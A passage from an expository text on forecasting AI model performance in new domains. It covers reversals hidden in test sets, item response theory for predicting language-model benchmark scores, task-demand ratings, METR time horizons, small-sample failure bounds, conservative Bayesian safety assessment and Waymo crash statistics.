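Choosing a model by its score in studied domains can also favour models that rely on shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) chose settings by accuracy on validation data that contained the same misleading cues as the training data. When the cue was simple, such as background brightness or a watermark, the chosen models relied on it almost exclusively. Their accuracy dropped steeply for groups in which the cue suggested the wrong answer. The same models were often perfectly accurate on the training examples from those groups, because they had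 memorised them.

### Reversals hidden inside a test set

Average accuracy over a new domain can hide groups of items on which models that score higher in the studied domain score lower. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups with a method they call OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new-domain items each model got right. The method gives each item a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights to make the correlation between accuracy in the studied domain and accuracy on the selected items as low as possible, while keeping the selection close to a chosen size.

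The models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell scans with a medical finding from scans without one, and a fifth collection served as the new domain. The correlation between the models' accuracy in the studied domains and their accuracy in the new one was 0.86 over all 71,433 new scans, but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 of them. The table lists the largest selections with a correlation below −0.3.

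| New domain | Items | Largest selection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other kinds of picture | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

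The items were selected with one set of models and the correlation was measured with another, so the reversal isn't specific to the models used for the search. The reversal weakened but persisted when the two sets contained different families of networks. Random selections of items kept the strong positive correlation. The items that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the items that produce the reversal are not simply the hardest ones.

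A negative correlation gives the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 80% on the selected 77% of scans and 50% on the rest, while a second has 78% on the selected scans and 80% on the rest. The second model is less accurate on the selected scans, but its overall accuracy is 78.5%, compared with 73.1% for the first. A hospital with the usual mix of patients should still choose the second model. If all its patients resembled the selected ones, the first model would be two percentage points more accurate.

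A subset can affect a real decision only if users can recognise it before they have the right answers, it makes up much more of their own data than of the test set, and the loss on it is large among the models they would seriously consider. It isn't clear that users could recognise the X-ray selection. One group of disorders affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of the selected scans and 61% of the full collection, so knowing about this group would hardly help a hospital identify the selected scans. Automatically generated descriptions of the selections in other datasets weren't reliable, and choosing the items least like the training data didn't reproduce the reversal.

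A subset that follows a visible boundary, such as patients from one ward, would be much more useful to know about. But even such a subset does not necessarily make performance hard to predict. *ODP-Bench* compared five methods of predicting performance on single categories of pictures that had no strong misleading cue. The methods' average rank correlation with true performance was between 0.64 and 0.79 in each category. *ODP-Bench* also reports that the methods failed on subgroups where such a cue was present.

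Salaudeen and colleagues write in their published abstract that the positive correlation "can be an artifact" of averaging over different kinds of items. This claim is well supported, but the average may still be right for users whose data have the same mix of items.

### Whether the usual tests are too mild

In a companion paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the frequent rising lines to the choice of datasets. They argue that most standard datasets lack the shifts that would lower a model's accuracy if it relied on a misleading cue. They derive conditions under which a shift does reveal such reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the line.

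Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates this concern using a model that detects collapsed lungs. Many of the training images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on new images from hospitals where the images also include treated patients, and detecting tubes more accurately would raise its score there. But it would still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

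This is a good reason for researchers testing resistance to misleading cues to use datasets in which scores in new domains do not rise with scores in studied ones. Such datasets are less helpful to a user who wants a forecast, because a collection chosen for lacking this relationship would exaggerate how often it is absent. The user needs to know how often the links between cues and answers change among domains like their own, and neither such a collection nor the standard datasets measure that.

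### From one new test set to another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model's good result in one new domain carries over to others. They trained seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo 2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using small samples from one of two datasets, SNLI or MNLI. At many points during training, they tested each model on the dataset it was learning from and on seven others.

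Scores on two new test sets will usually rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers used partial correlation. For each new test set, they fitted a curve that predicts the score from the score on the studied test set, and took the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose at some point in training the curves predict 70% on test set A and 60% on test set B, and the model scores 73% and 58%. The differences are +3 and −2 percentage points. The partial correlation is the correlation between these differences over all the points in training. It is positive if a model that does better than predicted on A also tends to do better than predicted on B.

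The partial correlation between the same two test sets could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The raw scores also varied widely.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (studied) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

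The two models' scores in the studied domain differ by less than two points, but the OPT model scores 16 points higher than the other on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS. Chance is 50% on all of these datasets. Someone who had tested the OPT model only on MNLI would have had no warning that it scored at about chance on PAWS.

These results don't contradict accuracy on the line, because they describe the variation that remains after partial correlation removes the line's trend. The evidence about this remaining variation is limited. Neighbouring points in a training run come from nearly the same model, so they provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests, and strong correlations of either sign can arise by chance. The researchers used only three runs per setting and one kind of task, and both model families are well behind current ones. The large gaps between test sets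 are harder to dismiss, and they support treating each new test set as one domain among many.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested large pretrained models that handle both images and text on five image datasets, without training them on any of the five. On the items that had reversed the correlation for ordinary networks, these models showed positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models weren't trained on either domain, so both domains were new to them, or both were familiar if the models had seen the public images during pretraining. The test therefore can't show whether fine-tuning such a model on one domain would bring the reversal back.

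### Choosing between models

Outside the original experiments, the overall pattern has held up well. Miller and colleagues cite similar linear trends in object detection, language processing and magnetic resonance imaging. A buyer who knows only the studied scores, and has no reason to suspect a misleading cue, should normally prefer a model with 90% accuracy to one with 75%. Most exceptions involve models with similar studied scores, or one model at different stages of training.

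The line also helps researchers judge claims of robustness. If a new training method raises accuracy in both domains and the model stays on the old line, the developers have built a better model but haven't reduced the drop expected at that level of accuracy. To show that they have reduced it, they need a model above the line. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both accuracies and plotting them alongside those of other models.

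When models have similar scores in the studied domain, testing them on a few labelled items from the new domain can be more useful than testing them further in the old one. For example, two tissue classifiers that are both 95% accurate at the studied hospitals might be 95% and 50% accurate at a new one. On 20 independent samples from the new hospital, the first would make about one error and the second about ten.

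Smaller differences between models take more labels to detect. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracies is about √(0.10/n), or 3.2 points with 100 labeled items and 1 point with 1,000. A hundred labels can therefore rule out a much worse model, but they can't reliably separate two models whose accuracies differ by two points.

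## Predicting a language model's scores on unseen tasks

Developers run many language models on the same tasks, so a forecaster often has a large table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each task. A model that does well on law questions usually does well on chemistry too. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) compiled such a table for 65 models and found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance. At most three factors stood out from what random data would produce. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in human test scores, and they call the unobserved quantities behind it latent abilities.

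The 70% partly reflects the choice of models, which range from ones with half a billion parameters to large commercial systems such as GPT-4.1. Overall strength is bound to explain most of the differences across such a wide range. It would probably explain less among leading models of similar strength.

A model's general ability also can't explain why it scores 90% on one task and 40% on another. To explain the difference, a forecaster needs to know how hard the tasks are.

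### Item response theory

Item response theory, which examiners use to design tests for people, places the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each item on one scale. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply this chance rises with ability. (Recht and colleagues' explanation of accuracy on the line has a similar form, but uses a normal curve.)

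Suppose a new model correctly answers 12 of 16 items that all have difficulty b = 0 and a = 1. The best-fitting ability θ gives p = 0.75, so θ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A second task, which the model has not been tested on, has equal numbers of items with difficulty 0, 1 and 2, all with a = 1.

| Difficulty | θ − b | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 2 | −0.90 | 29% |
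| All items | | 52% |

The forecast for the second task is therefore 52%. Its uncertainty depends on how precisely the 16 answers determine θ. Each answer contributes Fisher information of a²p(1 − p), and the standard error of θ is one over the square root of the total. Here the total is 3 and the standard error is 0.58, which corresponds to about 12 percentage points in the forecast. The tester could have reduced this uncertainty without adding items by choosing 16 with a = 2 that the model gets right half the time. The total would then be 16, the standard error 0.25 and the uncertainty in the forecast about 5 points.

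With several abilities, θ becomes a list and each item has a weight for each ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)))

For example, a word problem might have weights of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.2 for reading, a difficulty of 1 and a = 1. A model with a mathematics ability of 2 and a reading ability of 0 would have a 65% chance of solving it, while a model with these abilities swapped would have a 35% chance. A formula with only one ability might well give both models the same chance.

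### 112 tasks from 16 answers

Krumdick and colleagues used this approach to predict scores on tasks a model had not tried. They ran their 65 models on 109,564 items, which make up 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks and cover subjects such as law, chemistry, mathematics and programming. They then randomly divided the models 20 times into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, and followed these steps.

1. From the 55 models' answers to all the tasks, estimate each item's difficulty, discrimination and weights.
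2. Give a test model one item from a set of 16 calibration tasks, and estimate its abilities from the result. The estimate starts from the average of the 55 models, so a single answer can't move it far.
3. Choose the next item that should most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions, and repeat.
4. Use the estimated abilities to predict the model's score on each of 112 other tasks, and compare this with its actual score on 128 items per task.

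The formula has one general ability that counts for every item and two others whose weights differ between items. On average, its predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points after 16 items and less than 6 after 128.

The researchers compared the method with several simpler ones. The simplest uses the average score of the 55 other models on a task as its forecast, so it doesn't improve as the test model answers more items. A formula with a single ability did about as well as the full method for the first few items, but then fell behind. A separate regression for each task, which predicts the task score directly from the answers to the calibration items, became the best method at about a thousand items.

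For comparison, the researchers also tested the model on items from the task itself and estimated its score from the share of right answers, pulled towards the other models' average. The error was 8.5 points with 16 items and 6.4 points with 32. So 16 well-chosen items from elsewhere provided roughly as much information about each of the 112 tasks as 25 or 30 items from that task would have. Even a perfect forecast of a model's true accuracy would have missed the observed scores by about 3 points, because scores based on 128 items are noisy.

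Some items require 60 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as others. Choosing items by token count as well as information further cut the number of tokens needed for an error of 7 points, from 141,000 to 22,000. Picking the items that required the fewest tokens worked much worse, because they provided too little information.

An average error of 7 points can hide much larger errors on some tasks. The average would be the same if, for instance, the forecasts were off by 5 points on 101 of the tasks and by 25 points on the other 11. The largest errors were on SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), MATH (competition problems) and BBH (reasoning puzzles). Adding extra abilities made MATH much easier to predict, but SQuAD remained hard to predict even after 128 items. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, was the hardest model to predict with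 few items. A forecast based on general ability would be expected to do worst on a model with an unusual mix of strengths.

The held-out tasks were also not very different from the calibration tasks. One benchmark, MMLU, supplied 57 of the 163 tasks, each on a different school or professional subject, and a random division almost always puts some of them in each group. A forecast for high-school physics can then be based partly on answers about college biology in the same multiple-choice format. Holding out whole benchmarks would be a stricter test.

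The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A small trial with one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no significant loss of accuracy. Nearly all the tasks are short and have clear right answers, so the results may not extend to long projects or conversations.

### New to one model or new to all

The 112 tasks were unseen only in that the test model had not tried them. The 55 other models had answered every item, and the method used their answers to estimate how hard each item was. It also used the properties of the held-out items to choose the calibration items.

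The 52% forecast in the worked example depended on knowing that the items had difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. The same model would score 89% if all the items had a difficulty of −1, and 13% if they all had a difficulty of 3. An accurate estimate of the model's ability can't show how difficult the items are.

A forecaster who has other models' answers on a task is in the same position as a vendor who knows how older models did at the eleventh hospital. This is common, since the developers of a new model can look up hundreds of earlier results on public benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues offer these developers a way to estimate scores on a hundred benchmarks without running them all. But a company that wants to use a model for a kind of work that no model has done before has no such answers, and must infer the difficulty from the task itself.

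### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces a method for predicting these scores, called ADeLe. A language model rates each test item using 18 scoring guides, each of which describes levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven guides cover general capabilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual the item is and how much work it contains. (Ten easy additions in one question are harder to get completely right than one, though they require no more mathematical skill.) A further score measures how hard the answer is to guess.

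For example, in a well-known psychological test, people have to say where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. The task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model that can cope only up to level 2 on the first scale will probably fail, however good it is at arithmetic.

The researchers rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and ran 15 language models on them. For each model, they trained a random forest to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would get it right. They could then forecast the model's results on a new task from the text of its items alone.

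They compared this with two predictors that work directly from the text. One was a random forest that used embeddings, which represent the words of a question as lists of numbers. The other was a small language model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives each predictor's AUC for distinguishing items the model got right from those it got wrong, averaged across models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

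| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from studied tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks held out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks held out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On studied tasks, the demand ratings predicted scores little better than the text embeddings did. On held-out benchmarks, the ratings kept most of their predictive value, while the embeddings did no better than chance. This suggests that the embeddings had mainly helped identify which benchmark an item came from.

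The drop in AUC on held-out benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons. The benchmarks covered different combinations of demands, so some held-out items were unlike anything in the training data, and there were too few very hard items to show where the strongest models fail.

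Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, gives the method's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure closely matches GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 in the 2025 version, which was for new items from studied tasks. If the figure comes from that AUC, it is not a percentage of correct predictions and does not apply to new tasks. GPT-4o's AUC was lower on held-out tasks (0.85) and held-out benchmarks (0.83).

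An AUC also measures only ranking, while forecasting a score requires calibrated probabilities. The typical gap between predicted and actual success rates was 1 percentage point on studied tasks, 2 on held-out tasks and 4 on held-out benchmarks. These gaps are small, but the error on a single benchmark could be larger, because when items from several benchmarks are combined, forecasts that are too high for one can offset forecasts that are too low for another.

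The method still has to assume that items with the same demand ratings are equally hard for a given model, whichever domain they come from. This is the covariate-shift assumption with demand ratings in place of raw inputs. If a new task is hard for a reason that none of the scales covers, such as finding one's way around a building, the forecast will be too optimistic. Zhou and colleagues list navigation among the abilities that their guides don't fully cover.

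### From one benchmark to another

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) provide encouraging evidence within a single subject, mathematics. They defined 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and had a language model mark which ones each item requires, with experts checking samples. They then estimated 41 models' abilities on one benchmark and predicted the models' answers on another. They did this for every pair of three benchmarks, in both directions.

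The method doesn't require earlier answers to the target items, because it gives them all the same default difficulty and discrimination. Its predictions for a model vary only with the abilities each item requires. The mean AUC still ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across the six pairs (the abstract gives 0.86 as the upper end), compared with a little over 0.81 for new items from the same benchmark.

The comparison with other methods is much less informative. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.50 for item response theory with a single ability, but no other result was possible, because a single ability and equal difficulties give every item the same prediction. The default difficulty could also make the predicted score far too high for an unusually hard benchmark or far too low for an unusually easy one, and the AUC would not show this error. Results in physics, chemistry and computer science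 were similar, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.79, but each subject had its own list of abilities. The study therefore doesn't test whether a model's results in mathematics can predict its results in chemistry.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested transfer between different kinds of work and found none. They studied AI agents on three benchmarks that cover customer service, calling software functions and medical diagnosis. They used the record of an agent's actions, and the responses it received, to predict whether an attempt at a task would succeed. They trained a network to represent these records so that successes and failures lie far apart. For a task outside the training data, the network received four successful and four failed attempts as examples, then classified the other attempts by which group they resembled more.

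| Training data | AUC, customer service | AUC, function calls | AUC, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| One other benchmark | 0.76–0.80 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.62 |
| Both other benchmarks | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| All three benchmarks | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| None (random network) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Training on other benchmarks gave worse predictions than leaving the network untrained. A random network preserves the general similarities between records, and training elsewhere apparently replaced these with distinctions that didn't matter in the new domain. Adding a second outside benchmark to the training data changed little, but adding a second model raised the AUC for an unseen model from 0.80 to 0.84. The signs of success were thus similar across models but differed across kinds of work.

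This is a different problem from forecasting a score, since the network is given each attempt before judging it. The network also learned from only two foreign benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that training on fifty would fail. But it fits what Zhou and colleagues found with embeddings. In both studies, features that a network learned from text lost their predictive value in a new domain, while demands that people had defined in advance kept more of theirs. A forecaster with few studied domains is probably safer starting with such demands than letting a network find its own features.

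### Differences in ability between kinds of work

How much a forecast can go wrong depends on how uneven a model's abilities are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares models on nine benchmarks using a common unit. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon h as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For a task of length t, the chance of success is

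p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

This is an item response theory model in which the logarithm of task length is the difficulty and β is the discrimination. For multiple-choice tests, METR also accounts for guessing.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter. With METR's typical β of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use would complete half of the 100-minute software tasks and about 3% of the 100-minute computer-use tasks. Assuming that its software success rate also applied to computer use would overestimate its success there by about 47 percentage points.

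That calculation extends the curve well beyond the lengths of the tasks in the computer-use benchmarks, and METR had to assume the value of β for those benchmarks because it had only overall scores. But the gap is too large for a moderate error in β to remove. One possible cause is inaccurate mouse clicking, which was involved in 75% of the failures that the designers of one computer-use benchmark examined. Programming questions could not have revealed this weakness, because none of them requires a mouse.

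The levels are now far out of date, since horizons in most of these domains were doubling every two to six months. The gaps also change when domains progress at different speeds. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. If horizons for software tasks double every four months, they grow 32-fold while Tesla's doubles, so the ratio between the two grows 16-fold. A forecaster can't assume that a ratio measured on one generation of models holds for the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks newer models, still describes AI capabilities as uneven and predicts that horizons for economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude.

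Models' abilities are also uneven across text-only tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' ability scores, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models were better at logic, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's beliefs. Even a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had some of these advantages, though its knowledge was limited. Someone who tested such a model only on logic puzzles would overestimate how well it would answer history questions.

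Task length is a simple demand rating, but METR found domains where it doesn't work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for videos at least 15 times as long. The price clients paid for freelance programming jobs did not predict whether o1 could do them. A forecaster can check for this by plotting success against the proposed measure of difficulty, but only in domains where models have already been tested.

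METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, because benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, so developers can train models on similar ones. The benchmarks also come mostly from fields where AI is relatively strong. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the nine benchmarks barely test.

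## Judging reliability from few failures and few domains

Tests of a good model often find few or no errors. Suppose a second model gets all 2,000 items right in the ten-domain example. Its true error rate could still be above 0%, and how far above depends on whether the next items come from the same ten domains or from an eleventh.

### The rule of three

If every item fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

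(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 items, the limit is about 0.15%.

This limit applies to further items from the same mix of the same ten domains. To judge an eleventh domain, the testers have to count domains rather than individual items. Suppose a share s of all domains has an error rate above some acceptable level. The chance that ten randomly drawn domains are all within that level is (1 − s)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when s is 26%. So even if all ten tested domains have acceptable error rates, about a quarter of all domains could still have unacceptable ones.

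| Randomly drawn domains, all within the limit | Share of all domains that could still exceed it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

(The 26% is a limit at 95% confidence, so it is higher than the 9% from the ranking argument, which is an average.)

The testers also don't know each domain's true error rate, only that 200 items from each domain produced no failures. A domain with an error rate above 1.5% would have a less than 5% chance of producing no failures in 200 items. Allowing for that chance raises the bound from 26% to 27%, so the testers can be 95% confident that at most 27% of domains have an error rate above 1.5%.

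The central mistake in this kind of forecast is applying the error limit from the tested domains to a new one. Suppose that one domain in five has a fault that causes 10% errors, and that the model makes no errors elsewhere. Ten randomly chosen domains have an 11% chance of all being free of the fault. If they are, testers who check 2,000 items will find no errors and report an error rate below 0.15%, even though the average over all domains is 2% and one new domain in five has a 10% error rate. Testing 20,000 items in the same ten domains would lower the reported limit to 0.015% but would hardly improve the testers' knowledge of an eleventh domain.

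Without an assumption about how errors are spread over domains, the upper limit that the 2,000 items give on the chance of error for a random item from a new domain is 26%, the same as ten items from ten different domains would give. The chance would be that high if the model got everything wrong in 26% of domains and everything right in the others. This extreme case may well be implausible, but the testers need other evidence to exclude it, such as how much earlier models' error rates varied between domains.

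### Intervals for small samples

The rule of three applies only when a test has no failures. The table compares several standard methods on a test of 20 items, with no failures and with one.

| Method | No failures in 20 | One failure in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% |
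| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| Laplace's rule (single estimate) | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The normal approximation fails in both columns. With no failures, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. With one failure, the interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper end is about ten points lower than that of the exact interval.

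The exact interval excludes error rates at which a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. The rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side, so its limit for 20 items (15%) is lower than the exact interval's (16.8%). The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After x failures in n items, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%.

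Laplace's rule of succession is the average of that same distribution:

probability that the next item fails = (x + 1)/(n + 2)

Testers can also apply the rule to domains. If all ten tested domains are within the limit, the chance that an eleventh exceeds it is 1/12, or about 8%. This estimate depends on the uniform prior, which amounts to expecting, before any testing, that half of all domains will exceed the limit. That is probably too pessimistic for a mature product.

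Bowyer and colleagues checked the intervals by simulation. They drew true accuracies at random, generated tests of 3 to 100 items, and counted how often each interval contained the true value. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had about the right coverage at every test size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for ordinary use. The exact interval is still a reasonable choice for a safety limit, where a limit that is too high does less harm than one that is too low.

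In simulations with grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage in small tests, so a better formula for 20 items doesn't remove the need to account for domains.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety engineers often have to judge a system that has rarely or never failed. They can use a Bayesian calculation to combine its record with other evidence, such as how carefully its makers designed and checked it, but this requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. With few or no failures, the result depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

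Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others for systems such as nuclear reactor protection, requires only a partial statement of belief. An assessor might say, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below our design goal g." Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer. If the system has not failed and the assessor wants to show that its rate is below a limit p, the worst prior puts the 90% exactly at g and the other 10% just above p. After n trials without failure,

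odds that the rate is below p = prior odds × [(1 − g)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and they assumed a design goal of one hundredth of that rate. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1, so driving only has to raise them by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality.

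A widely cited RAND Corporation study used the classical rule of three and arrived at 275 million miles of testing. With only 10% prior confidence in the goal, the conservative method requires 476 million. An assessor who claims 90% confidence when only 10% is justified would do about 400 million miles too little testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from simple backup systems that bring the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. That confidence would be much harder to justify for the machine-learning parts alone.

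One failure changes the result a lot. After one fatality, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles to support a limit of about 0.4 fatalities per 100 million miles. The conservative method, with the same 90% prior confidence as before, requires 3.88 billion.

All these figures are based on the assumption that every mile carries the same risk, miles are independent, and neither the car nor its surroundings change. Zhao and colleagues also consider a move to a new city. The car has driven 69 million miles in City A without a fatality, just enough to support the claim there, and the assessor now wants to make the same claim for City B.

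| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous than City A | Further fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point greatly increases the miles needed in City B because the worst-case prior assigns that doubt to the possibility that City A is almost perfectly safe and City B is just over the limit. Safe miles in City A are no evidence against this possibility. If the doubt is 20 points, City B needs more miles than City A did, because the assessor had 90% confidence in the design goal for City A and has only a weaker comparison for City B. Beyond a certain point, extra safe miles in City A increase the number needed in City B.

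Expanding use in stages is one way to limit the risk. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) analyses how safe operation so far can support a prediction for a limited further period. The analysis again treats accidents as independent events with a constant probability.

The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned move. If the log gives only the total number of failures, without separating false alarms from missed dangers, even an analysis meant to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their example of conditions uniform enough for the calculation covers only one software version, at urban junctions with traffic lights, on dry days, at 10 to 15 metres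 per second.

### How fast confidence falls

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, dispense with prior beliefs. Their problem comes from nuclear plants, where a protection system has to respond to several classes of emergency. Engineers test it on nᵢ simulated emergencies of class i and see no failures. In use, class i makes up a share pᵢ of all emergencies. The 95% upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about

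3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

If the tests have the same mix of classes as actual use, every pᵢ/nᵢ equals one over the total number of tests, and the formula becomes the rule of three. If the mix differs, the limit depends on the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use.

In their example, only six of the 3,000 tests (0.2%) are in the rarest of the five classes. The first and last limits in the table come from their paper. The other figures follow from their exact method, which gives slightly lower limits than the formula above.

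| Share of the rare class in actual use | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Confidence that the rate is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in the tests | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 74% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 47% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 10.2% | 4.0% | 6% |

A change in 1% of the emergencies is thus enough to make a well-supported claim about as likely to be false as true. All 3,000 tests succeeded, but only six involved the class that became more common.

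Testing the rare class more takes fairly little work. Running 300 extra tests of that class lowers the limit in the last row from 4.0% to 0.22%. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original 0.1% holds as long as no class's share grows by more than ten percentage points.

The method assumes that tests are independent, that engineers notice every failure, and that the failure rate within each class stays the same. It also requires a complete list of classes. If the classes are domains, a new domain is a class with no tests, so its failure rate could be anything up to 100%. When 5% of use moves to such a domain, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is at least 5%, no matter how much testing was done in other domains.

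### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the longest safety records of any machine-learning system. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company puts the difference at 841 crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance.

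If those crashes were independent and the human rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 79% to 85%, so chance can't explain the result, at least for the mix of roads and conditions in which the cars drove. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's overall figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, which complicates such comparisons.

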